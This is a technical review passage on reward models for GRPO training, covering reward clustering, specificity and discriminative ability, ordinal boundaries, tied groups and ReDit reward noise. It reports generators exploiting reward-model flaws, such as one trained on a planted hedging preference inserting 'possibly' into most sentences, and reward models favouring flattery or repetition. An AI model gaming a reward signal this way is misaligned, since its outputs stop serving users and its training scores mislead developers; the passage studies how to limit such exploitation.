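A good boundary separates better texts from worse ones and has few scores close to it. Such boundaries are hard to find because a classifier outputs a score for each text, not the text's true quality. Viswanathan and colleagues propose two measures for judging a set of levels, and a method, reward clustering, that estimates the levels without retraining the classifier.

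### Discriminative ability and specificity

Discriminative ability is the probability that a classifier scores a better text above a worse one. Specificity is the probability that it gives two equally good texts the same score, and oversensitivity is one minus specificity. Exact ties between continuous scores almost never happen, so both measures include a tolerance ε, and any gap up to ε counts as a tie:

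$$D(\varepsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \;\big|\; u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Spec}(\varepsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \;\big|\; u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

Here *r* is the score of a text and *u* is its true quality.

The question about a 2019 Wimbledon winner has at least six correct answers. ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, scored them and two wrong names as follows.

| Name | Won in 2019 | ArmoRM score |
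| --- | --- | --- |
| Novak Djokovic | men's singles | 0.084 |
| Simona Halep | women's singles | 0.074 |
| Barbora Strýcová | women's doubles | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | women's doubles | 0.042 |
| Jack Sock | nothing | 0.035 |
| Robert Farah | men's doubles | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | men's doubles | 0.031 |
| Martina Hingis | nothing | 0.031 |

With a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM scores the correct name higher in 7 of the 12 pairs that contain one correct and one wrong name, so its discriminative ability is 58%. The other 16 pairs contain two equally good names, either both correct or both wrong. Only 3 of these pairs tie, so its specificity is 19%.

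Skywork V1 put Djokovic 18 points above Farah. Viswanathan and colleagues report a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25% with a tolerance of 3 points, but their published scores allow at most 3 ties in 16, which would be a specificity of 19%.

Most benchmarks for reward models don't detect this problem because they treat one answer in every pair as better. Accuracy at zero tolerance is a weighted sum of the two measures, and the weight on specificity is the share of pairs whose answers are equally good. If a benchmark has no such pairs, a reward model can reach 100% accuracy with zero specificity.

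Raising the tolerance, the gap below which two scores count as tied, increases specificity and lowers discriminative ability. But the tolerance applies only to the measurement, and GRPO still trains on every gap, however small. Quantising the scores removes the gaps within each level, so outputs in the same level receive equal rewards during training.

### Why raw scores average at most 5/6

Viswanathan and colleagues assume that true quality comes in whole steps, such as 0 for a bad text and 1 for a good one, and that the score follows it with a limited error:

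$$r = s\,u + d + \eta, \qquad |\eta| < \tfrac{s}{2}$$

where *s* is the number of points that one step of quality is worth, *d* is a constant and η is the error, meaning any bonus or penalty that the text doesn't deserve.

If we measure scores in steps, *s* is 1 and *d* is 0. Bad texts then score between −0.5 and 0.5, and good texts between 0.5 and 1.5. Every good text outscores every bad one, so discriminative ability is perfect at zero tolerance. Specificity is zero, because two good texts almost never get exactly the same score.

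To see how much a tolerance can help, suppose the errors are spread evenly over their range. The difference between two such errors lies between −1 and 1, and it exceeds a value *t* between 0 and 1 with probability (1 − *t*)²/2.

- Two equally good texts differ only by their errors. The chance that the gap exceeds ε in one direction or the other is (1 − ε)², so specificity is 1 − (1 − ε)², or 2ε − ε².
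- A good text leads a bad one by 1 plus the difference between their errors. This lead is ε or less only if the errors cancel at least 1 − ε of it, which has a probability of ε²/2. Discriminative ability is therefore 1 − ε²/2.

The average of the two measures is

$$T(\varepsilon) = \frac{D(\varepsilon) + \mathrm{Spec}(\varepsilon)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon - \frac{3}{4}\varepsilon^2$$

Its slope, 1 − 3ε/2, reaches zero at ε = 2/3, where the average is 1/2 + 2/3 − 1/3, or 5/6.

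| Tolerance, in steps | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

With a threshold at 0.5, halfway between the average scores of bad and good texts, every good text gets a reward of 1 and every bad text gets 0. Both measures equal 1 for any tolerance below 1, so the average is also 1.

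That result holds only if the threshold is in the right place. If it is too high by a fraction *m* of a step, that fraction of the good texts falls into the lower level. If the sample has as many pairs of good texts as pairs of bad ones, the average is then 1 − *m* + *m*²/2, which drops below 5/6 once *m* exceeds about 0.18. At half a step, the threshold splits the good texts in half and the average is 0.63. This is still better than raw scores at zero tolerance, but discriminative ability has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

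### When errors exceed half a step

When errors are larger than half a step, the assumed bound on η fails. The scores of good and bad texts then overlap, so no threshold can separate them and raw scores can't rank them perfectly.

Viswanathan and colleagues also work out a version without the bound, in which the errors follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ and quality is either good or bad. With the threshold at the midpoint and ρ = *s*/σ,

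$$D = \Phi(\rho/2)^2, \qquad \mathrm{Spec} = 1 - 2\,\Phi(\rho/2)\,\Phi(-\rho/2)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below *z*. They prove that the threshold has a higher average than raw scores for every ρ and every tolerance from 0 up to 1.

The average can hide a considerable loss. If a step equals two standard deviations of error, raw scores at zero tolerance rank a good text above a bad one in 92% of pairs, while the threshold places the good text in a higher level in only 71%. The threshold still has the higher average, 0.72 compared with 0.68 for raw scores at their best tolerance, because it ties 73% of the equally good pairs. Weighting the two measures equally treats removing a false difference as being as valuable as keeping a true one, and the proof does not show that this weighting is right for training a generator.

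Even the Gaussian version assumes that errors are centred on zero and have the same spread for good and bad texts. If the classifier generally overrates repetitive texts, as it did when it gave "Wonderful wonderful wonderful wonderful" a score of 0.99, its errors on those texts aren't centred on zero. Like held-out accuracy, both measures would miss this problem if such texts were rare in the sample used to calculate the probabilities.

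Known biases in reward models may or may not be small enough (worth less than half a step of quality), depending on the model and the prompt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five strong reward models and found that biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence persist. They also found new biases related to answer order and the writing styles of particular models.

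The assumption that quality comes in steps is also open to dispute. Viswanathan and colleagues defend it by arguing that people can perceive only a limited number of differences between answers. *IRPM* (2026) instead treats ties as a failure to tell answers apart. Its reward model writes a numerical grade for each answer, and it gave both answers the same grade in 8.2% of benchmark pairs. Averaging eight sampled grades per answer removed most of these ties. Every tie is a mistake on a benchmark where one answer is always better, but in reward training, averaging might only restore differences unrelated to quality.

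### How reward clustering works

Reward clustering chooses the levels afresh for each batch of answers. It has five steps:

1. The reward model scores each answer in the usual way. It then scores each one another *T* times with dropout, which switches off a small random part of the network on each pass, so the scores vary slightly.
2. The standard deviation of the repeated scores serves as an estimate of how uncertain each score is.
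3. For each pair of answers, the method calculates the probability that their scores differ by less than a set amount Δ.
4. It merges answers into clusters, starting with the most similar, and stops before any cluster would contain a pair whose probability is *p*\* or lower.
5. It ranks the clusters by average score and gives them whole-number rewards in that order.

The calculation in step 3 treats each score as Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

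$$P(|r_i - r_j| < \Delta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - (\mu_i - \mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta - (\mu_i - \mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

The rule in step 4 is called complete linkage because every pair in a cluster must pass the test. A looser rule could put a chain of answers in one cluster, with each answer close to the next but the first and last far apart.

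Skywork V1's scores for seven of the Wimbledon names show the effect. Viswanathan and colleagues set Δ to 10 and *p*\* to 0.8 for this model. If every score had a standard deviation of 2, two names could share a cluster when their scores were within about 7.6 points of each other.

| Name | Correct? | Skywork V1 score | Reward after clustering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 | 1 |
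| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 | 1 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 | 1 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 | 0 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 | 0 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 | 0 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 | 0 |

Clustering removes the 7-point gap between Djokovic and Hsieh, and Farah no longer scores below Sock. But the two men's doubles champions get the same score as the two wrong names, because Skywork V1's error was too large for the method to correct. Hsieh and Cabal also fall into different clusters, although their original scores are only 7.2 points apart. Two scores can each be close to a third without being close to each other, so some boundary has to divide a close pair.

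Unlike quantiles, clusters can be any size, so all the answers to a prompt can form one cluster if their scores are close enough. But the whole-number rewards don't reflect how far apart the clusters are.

Viswanathan and colleagues used a dropout rate of 2% and four repeated scores throughout. They chose the other settings for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts, whose answers they had sorted into groups of equal quality.

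| Reward model | Δ | *p*\* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V1 and V2 | 10 | 0.8 |
| GRM | 5 | 0.6 |
| ArmoRM | 0.08 | 0.8 |

For ArmoRM, 0.08 is wider than the range of scores in the Wimbledon example. With small dropout variances, all eight names would form a single cluster and the generator would learn nothing from them.

The repeated scoring slowed GRPO training from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts a minute on machines with eight H100 processors, increasing its running time by 15%.

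It isn't clear how much the dropout contributes. Dropout estimates the network's uncertainty, but a classifier can be consistently wrong. If it adds the same bonus for "wonderful" on every pass, the estimated variance stays small and only Δ determines whether the bonus survives. For Skywork V1, the average of the two measures stayed between 70.7 and 70.9 with 3 to 12 repeated scores. But the main results give 74.9 for the default of four repeats and 70.8 for raw scores. Clustering therefore had almost no effect in the test that varied the repeats, so that test is a poor guide to whether the repeats matter. A version with a fixed variance would show whether the extra scoring is worth the computation.

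### Tests on questions with several right answers

In the Ties section of RewardBench 2, a benchmark published by Malik and colleagues, each prompt has one or more good answers and at least three bad ones. Viswanathan and colleagues treated the answers within each group as equal. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and set the tolerance at 10% of their spread, which was the best setting for raw scores in most cases.

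They compared clustering with three other ways of processing the scores. Clipping limits the most extreme 20% of scores, ensembling averages four dropout scores, and the median threshold gives the upper half of the answers a reward of 1. Each cell gives discriminative ability, then specificity, both in percent.

| Reward model | Raw | Clipping | Ensembling | Median threshold | Clustering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
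| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 99.0 / 44.2 | 99.2 / 42.2 | 67.6 / 60.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 98.0 / 43.4 | 98.1 / 44.2 | 67.3 / 60.1 | 96.0 / 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 92.9 / 33.9 | 94.7 / 32.0 | 66.5 / 59.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 93.0 / 33.1 | 93.6 / 34.8 | 65.7 / 58.7 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

Clustering had the highest average of the two measures for every reward model. The gain over raw scores ranged from 1.5 points for Skywork V2 to 11.4 for GRM. Ensembling didn't help, so the gain came from the grouping rather than from averaging out the dropout. The median threshold scored poorly on discriminative ability because it always passes half of the answers, however many are good.

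Clustering looks worse under the benchmark's own scoring, which includes the share of prompts on which every good answer outscores every bad one. Clustering lowered this share from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM. The benchmark's overall score, which also rewards a small spread among good answers, fell for all four reward models. Viswanathan and colleagues rightly object that this score allows oversensitivity below a certain size, but their own average also allows rankings to be lost.

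Neither way of scoring can show where the boundaries should lie, because benchmark scores are a poor guide to training results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation between the two, which is consistent with Malik and colleagues' results. Training runs would test the choice of boundaries more directly.

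### An experiment with planted hedging

Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model with a known flaw. They wanted it to reward following precise instructions and, to a lesser degree, cautious wording. Cautious texts used words such as "possibly" and "maybe" and avoided ones such as "very" and "absolutely".

The researchers sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and paired them in two ways. In most pairs, the answers had the same style, but only one followed the instructions. In the rest, the answers were equally correct, and the preferred one hedged. These spurious preferences made up 10% of one training set and 20% of another. The researchers trained a reward model on each set, then used it to train a generator.

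With raw scores, the generator got better at following instructions at first, then got worse. In the 20% setting, it hedged heavily at the expense of the task. One prompt was a riddle about something easy to get into but hard to get out of. After 32 training steps, the generator answered that it was "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar but most likely a Casino". By step 112, it was inserting "possibly" into most of its sentences. The decline was milder in the 10% setting.

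With clustered scores, the generator kept its ability to follow instructions and hedged less. At step 64, its answer to the riddle was plainer but still hedged somewhat, and it hadn't changed by step 112. Clipping worked well in the 10% setting but failed badly in the 20% setting.

This experiment is good evidence that clustering can limit exploitation of a small preference between equally good answers. The researchers repeated each run three times, and the benefit appeared on a measure other than the reward model, a program that checks whether answers follow the prompts' instructions. They planted the preference in pairs of equally correct answers, so it is the kind of flaw that the theory describes. The experiment doesn't test a classifier that gives a high score to a bad text for some other reason.

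### Training with four real reward models

The largest test used the four reward models from the Ties comparison to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, with the reward model supplying the only reward. Half of the 60,000 prompts were maths problems and checkable instructions, and half were real conversations with chatbots. Viswanathan and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt, tried a weak (β = 0.01) and a stronger (β = 0.05) KL penalty, and ran each setting with three random seeds.

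They tested the generators on school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH) and checkable instructions (IFEval), for a total of 24 comparisons between raw and clustered scores. They report that clustering was significantly better in 10 and never significantly worse. Both failures with clustered scores occurred on MATH, where the untrained model scored 47.2. The figures below are means and standard deviations over the three runs.

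| Reward model | Raw, weak penalty | Clustered, weak penalty | Raw, stronger penalty | Clustered, stronger penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

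The claim that clustering is "never significantly worse" is weak evidence here. With the stronger penalty, clustering lowered Skywork V2's average by 18 points. The resulting mean of 33.4 and standard deviation of 28.3 are consistent with two runs scoring near 50 and one near 1. In that failed run, the generator answered the worked examples in the test prompt instead of the question.

The researchers call a difference significant if the ranges of one standard deviation around the two means don't overlap. This test can't detect a single failed run out of three. If two runs score the same and the third scores *d* points lower, then

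$$\text{fall in the mean} = \frac{d}{3} \approx 0.33\,d, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{d}{\sqrt 3} \approx 0.58\,d$$

When one run's score drops, the standard deviation always grows by more than the mean falls, so the ranges overlap even if that run drops to zero. Three runs are also too few to rule out occasional failure, because a method that fails one time in five would have no failures in three runs about half the time.

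The same weakness affects some of the gains. ArmoRM's average with the weak penalty rose from 19.1 to 38.0, but this didn't count as significant either. The spread of the raw runs implies that one reached about 50, higher than the clustered average, while the other two collapsed. Of the eight MATH comparisons, only GRM's 6.4-point gain with the weak penalty is a clear difference by a stricter standard (Welch's *t*-test at the 5% level).

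In a summary posted with the paper, Viswanathan and colleagues leave out the qualification about significance and state that clustering maintained or improved every reward model's effectiveness for training. But Skywork V2's averages on MATH fell with both penalties.

The results suggest that clustering limits the damage from weaker reward models. Raw scores from GRM and ArmoRM made the generator worse at MATH than before training, except for GRM with the stronger KL penalty, and clustering recovered much of the loss. Clustering rarely added much where raw scores already worked. For GRM, strengthening the KL penalty helped more than clustering, raising the raw-score result from 39.5 to 48.5. For ArmoRM, the stronger penalty alone hardly helped, and clustering helped more.

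All of these runs used the same base model and training algorithm, and were tested only for accuracy on tasks with checkable answers. They therefore don't show whether clustering improves the tone or usefulness of open-ended writing, where developers most need reward models.

### Learning the boundaries from graded labels

Another approach is to ask people which of two answers they prefer and by how much. Some datasets record both. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) extends the usual training of reward models to these graded preferences.

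Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, go further and learn the boundaries between the grades. Their data have seven labels, from "significantly worse" through "about the same" to "significantly better". Numbering these from 1 to 7, the probability of label *k* is

$$P(k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - g) - \sigma(\zeta_{k-1} - g), \qquad g = r(y) - r(y')$$

where *g* is the gap between the scores of the two answers, σ is the logistic function, and the ζ's are six boundaries in increasing order, with ζ<sub>0</sub> at minus infinity and ζ<sub>7</sub> at plus infinity. Training adjusts the reward model and the boundaries together. If the middle level ran from −0.5 to 0.5, two answers with equal scores would have a 24% chance of the label "about the same".

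Training also needs a penalty on large boundaries. Once the model places every training example in its correct level, scaling up all scores and boundaries by the same factor keeps reducing the training loss, so without the penalty they would grow indefinitely.

Afsharrad and colleagues compared learning the boundaries jointly with the reward model against fitting them after its training. On 448 test pairs, the jointly trained model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best results with boundaries fitted afterwards were 16.1% and 48.7%. Random guessing among the seven labels would be exactly right 14% of the time. Reward clustering may have the same problem, because it also finds its levels in the scores of a finished reward model.

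The advantage was less consistent on standard benchmarks, where the main version beat the best of three simpler ways of using graded labels in 7 of 12 comparisons, all with a single random seed. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their model ranked two answers wrongly, the average gap between the scores was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary reward model. But the two models score on different scales, and the penalty on large boundaries tends to shrink the scale of their model. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation, which would remove any benefit that came from scale alone.

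This ordinal reward model's boundaries divide the gap between two answers' scores, not the scores themselves. Each answer's score remains continuous, so a generator trained on it could still learn from every small difference. The model is therefore an exception to Viswanathan and colleagues' description of ordinal reward models as structurally identical to quantised ones.

The learned boundaries could still give reward clustering the principled choice of Δ it lacks. The middle level covers the gaps that people tend to call "about the same", so its width could replace a value tuned on 13 prompts. Neither group tested this combination.

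*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that rates one answer at a time and gives a probability for each possible rating. Using the most likely rating would quantise the reward directly, with boundaries learned in training, while using the average rating would make it continuous again.

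## How do coarse and noisy scores affect training stability?

When scores have few levels, texts tie more often, and a group in which every text ties gives GRPO no training signal. Rewards also change abruptly, because a text that barely crosses a boundary gains a whole level. Adding noise breaks the ties, but GRPO then updates the generator on random differences as strongly as on real ones.

### When every text in a group ties

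If all eight texts in a group get a reward of 1, every text's difference from the mean is zero, as in the earlier hotel example, and so is the standard deviation. GRPO's formula then divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting the advantages to zero in this case. Some implementations instead add a small constant to the denominator, and *BV-Blend* (2026) shows that this also makes the advantages exactly zero. The same happens when all eight texts get a reward of 0, however bad they are.

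With two levels, if each text passes independently with probability *p*, a group of *G* texts ties with probability

$$P(\text{tie}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For eight texts and a pass rate of 5%, this is 0.95⁸ + 0.05⁸, or 66%.

| Pass rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |

Ties are therefore common early in training, when almost everything fails, and late, when almost everything passes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% would tie. Groups of 64 would reduce this only to 17%, partly because the model had solved 11% of the problems every time or never.

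When all outputs in a group get the same score, only the KL penalty still acts on the generator. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this with 190 maths problems that a small model solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The penalty dominated the updates, so training on these problems mainly kept the model close to its starting point.

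Tied scores can also stop a model from learning from a classifier. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a safety classifier could give eight refusals of a harmful request the full reward, leaving GRPO no difference between them to learn from. The model learned nothing from 30 prompts, each revisited about 80 times. It learned only when the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000 prompts, probably because more groups of responses then had both high and low rewards.

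*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends recording the share of tied groups from the first training step. Its remedies are a reward with a wider range of values, or an algorithm that rejects tied groups. With a learned classifier, however, finer reward levels bring back the small gaps between good texts that quantising is supposed to remove. Any tie between eight texts wastes computation, but it protects against exploitation only if the texts are good.

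Quantiles make ties much rarer. If every prompt produced the same spread of scores, all eight texts in a group would fall into the same one of five quantiles about once in 78,000 groups. But prompts differ, and nearly all the texts for an easy prompt may fall into the top quantile.

### When one text crosses a boundary

Suppose seven texts fail and an eighth scores 0.49, just below a threshold of 0.5. All eight advantages are zero. If a change of wording raises the eighth score to 0.51, its advantage jumps to +2.65. With *k* of *G* texts passing, the advantages are

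$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

With raw scores, the eighth text's advantage would change much less. If the other seven scores were evenly spaced from 0.10 to 0.40, it would rise only from 1.71 to 1.79.

Bay and Yearick show that the whole update is steadier than any single advantage suggests. The update points from the failing texts towards the passing ones and is scaled by the group's standard deviation.

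| Texts passing, out of 8 | Advantage if passing | Advantage if failing | Update multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none pass | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none fail | 0 |

When one text crosses the boundary, the multiplier rises from zero to two thirds of its maximum, and almost all of that increase depends on whether that text should have passed.

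Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a lone correct answer in a group of 16 answers to a multiple-choice question gets an advantage of 3.87, whether the model reasoned its way there or guessed. The clipping that GRPO takes from PPO doesn't prevent this, because it limits how far a token's probability moves, not the size of the advantage. A text that passes a classifier's threshold by mistake would be rewarded in the same way.

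### ReDit

ReDit tries to reduce both problems by adding noise to rule-based rewards, such as 1 for a correct maths answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wei and colleagues regard such rewards as resistant to exploitation, so they aim only for faster and steadier training.

ReDit changes one line of the training code. The generator samples a group of answers, the rules score them, and ReDit adds an independent random number to each score before GRPO calculates the advantages. The noise has a mean of zero and is either uniform between −*a* and +*a* or Gaussian with a standard deviation of *a*/√3. In the published code for GSM8K, *a* is a fraction of each reward's maximum. The main experiments use *a* = 0.05.

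Wei and colleagues trained six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, using groups of four answers. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 84.9% before training. After 9,000 steps, it scored 89.1% with plain GRPO and 90.8% with the better type of noise. On the harder MATH problems, its score rose from 39.0% to 48.0% with GRPO and 52.6% with ReDit.

The gain on GSM8K is 22 of the 1,319 test questions, and the tables don't include the spread across repeated runs. The MATH gain is larger and was measured on about 5,000 questions, so it is unlikely to be due to which questions were sampled.

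Wei and colleagues also report that 1,000 steps with ReDit beat 9,000 steps without it on every model. Their own tables are less uniform.

| Model and test | GRPO, 9,000 steps | ReDit, 1,000 steps (better noise type) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 89.07% | 89.16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 48.01% | 50.02% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.12% | 83.81% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 59.14% | 58.57% |

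On GSM8K, Qwen's lead is a single question, and Mistral-7B is an exception to the claim. In some runs, plain GRPO also improved very little after the first few thousand steps. On MATH, it scored 49.5% at step 2,000, which was higher than its final result, so comparing against step 9,000 overstates the saving in training.

The amount of noise mattered considerably. These are the GSM8K results for Qwen2.5-7B:

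| Noise size *a* | Gaussian, 1,000 steps | Gaussian, 9,000 steps | Uniform, 1,000 steps | Uniform, 9,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 85.70% | 89.07% | 85.70% | 89.07% |
| 0.01 | 85.97% | 89.54% | 85.67% | 89.09% |
| 0.05 | 89.02% | 90.46% | 89.16% | 90.76% |
| 0.1 | 87.64% | 90.07% | 88.17% | 89.61% |
| 0.3 | 87.87% | 89.46% | 87.49% | 88.78% |
| 0.5 | 86.81% | 88.95% | 86.73% | 87.87% |

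A noise size of 0.05 worked best with both types. At 0.5, the noise still helped early on, but the model ended up slightly worse than it did without noise. One schedule that varied the noise during training reached 91.8%.

The most relevant result for learned classifiers comes from the control experiment, which replaced the rules with a reward model's continuous scores. After 9,000 steps, accuracy was 88.2% without noise, 88.1% with Gaussian noise and 88.6% with uniform noise. The early advantage also mostly disappeared, with accuracies of 85.0%, 85.1% and 85.8% respectively at 1,000 steps. Wei and colleagues conclude that noise helps only when the rewards are discrete. The ReDit results therefore give no reason to add noise to a classifier's raw scores, and the experiments don't test whether adding noise to quantised scores would prevent exploitation.

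### Does the theory explain the gains?

Wei and colleagues support ReDit with three mathematical results. The first shows that zero-mean noise leaves the average gradient unchanged for the plain policy gradient. The proof doesn't apply to GRPO, the algorithm in their main experiments, because GRPO also divides by a standard deviation that depends on the noise.

The second result gives the variance that the noise adds to the gradient from one sampled answer:

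$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\rVert^2\big]$$

where σ is the noise's standard deviation, *o* is the answer and *q* the question. Wei and colleagues consider this variance useful, because it keeps the model moving when all rewards are equal and may carry it past regions where gradients explode. But the formula describes movement in random directions. It doesn't show that the movement improves the answers.

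Noise also can't do much to prevent exploding advantages, because GRPO's formula limits every advantage in a group of *G* to at most √(*G* − 1), with or without noise. For ReDit's groups of four, the limit is 1.73. The sharp gradient spikes that Wei and colleagues saw must therefore depend heavily on the other factor in the update, the gradient of the answer's log-probability.

The third result uses a bound by Razin and colleagues on how long training takes to raise the expected reward by a chosen amount:

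$$t \;\ge\; \Omega\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)]\big]^{-1/3}\Big)$$

Reward variance measures how widely the reward model's scores differ across the texts that the generator is likely to write. If it falls to an eighth of its value, the lower bound on training time doubles. Wei and colleagues add the noise's variance, σ², to the reward variance in this bound and conclude that noise speeds up training.

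Razin and colleagues' result doesn't show that noisy scores speed up training. They assume exact gradients, which average over everything random, so zero-mean noise would cancel out and leave their reward variance unchanged. Their footnote distinguishes reward variance from the variance of gradient estimates, and noise increases the latter. Useful learning needs a gap in scores between texts of unequal quality, which noise doesn't create. Their bound is also only a minimum training time, so lowering it doesn't mean that training finishes sooner.

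Among rewards between 0 and 1 with the same average, 0/1 rewards have the largest possible variance. Their variance is low only when nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail, so Wei and colleagues' further claim that discrete rewards have too little variance does not hold in general.

The experiments by Razin and colleagues support their claim. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models and measured true quality with a separate one. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the training reward and at 0.83 with the rise in true quality. But high variance does not prevent exploitation. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but true quality did not rise to match because that reward model was inaccurate.

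### Noise in a tied group

The main objection to adding noise under GRPO is that the division cancels the noise's size. If every raw reward equals *c*, the noisy rewards are *c* + ε<sub>i</sub>, and the advantages are

$$A_i = \frac{\varepsilon_i - \mathrm{mean}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{std}(\varepsilon)}$$

Multiplying all the noise by a hundred, or dividing it by a hundred, changes nothing. Suppose four equally correct answers get a reward of 1 and the following noise:

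| Answer | Noisy reward | Advantage without noise | Advantage with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.012 | 0 | +1.50 |
| B | 0.996 | 0 | −0.68 |
| C | 1.003 | 0 | +0.27 |
| D | 0.993 | 0 | −1.09 |

GRPO now discourages the correct answer D about as strongly as it would discourage a wrong answer in an evenly split group. The advantages average zero over many draws, so they don't favour any kind of answer, but each update moves the generator in a random direction. The small constant in the denominator, often 0.0001, has almost no effect unless the noise is nearly that small.

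*EFRame* (2025) describes the same mechanism with secondary rewards. When all answers in a group are equally correct, a small bonus for brevity determines every advantage, and training can penalise a correct answer for being long. The paper's remedy is to use binary rewards whenever possible. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) instead breaks ties with a measured reward for diversity, which at least pushes the generator in a chosen direction.

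The cancellation also makes ReDit's results hard to explain. In a tied group, noise of size 0.01 produces advantages as large as noise of size 0.05. In an untied group, neither has much effect: when one answer in four is correct, noise of size 0.05 raises the standard deviation by about 0.2%. The two settings should therefore train almost identically, but after 1,000 steps, accuracy was 86.0% with the smaller Gaussian noise and 89.0% with the larger.

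One possible reason is that the GSM8K rewards weren't purely discrete. A format reward in the published code subtracts 0.001 for each extra character after the answer. Four correct answers could differ by a few stray characters, and GRPO would turn the resulting small reward differences into full-sized advantages. Larger noise would hide more of these differences. Wei and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and chance differences between runs could also explain the result.

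Noise can indeed reduce the influence of small, consistent gaps under GRPO, unlike under the plain policy gradient. In a large group whose raw scores have standard deviation *s*, the average advantage becomes roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i] \approx \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

If a group contains only good texts and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.029, as in the earlier hotel example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cuts the texts' average advantages by 72%. The same noise cuts them by only 8% in a group that also contains poor texts and has a standard deviation of 0.234. Noise therefore weakens the classifier's small preferences among good texts more than it weakens the contrast with bad ones. A trainer could get the same effect without making any reward random by adding 0.1² to the variance before taking the square root.

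Mistakes by a pass-or-fail grader increase the standard deviation in a similar way. Rad and colleagues show that the average gap between the advantages of good and bad answers is *J*/σ, where *J* is again the difference between their chances of passing and σ is now the standard deviation of the rewards. If 95% of answers are good, a perfect grader gives a gap of 4.6. A grader that passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones gives a gap of 1.2, because most of the variation now comes from the grader's mistakes.

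TOLE's published update doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so that division can't explain why TOLE became sensitive to the amount of noise when its quantile boundaries were removed.

### Random rewards can raise scores by themselves

When all the answers in a group get the same score, adding noise to the scores amounts to training on random rewards. ReDit probably did this often. If Qwen2.5-7B's success rate in training was close to its initial test score of 84.9%, and correctness was the only reward, at least 52% of its groups of four answers would have tied.

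Random rewards have improved some models by surprising amounts. In experiments reviewed in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH test, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

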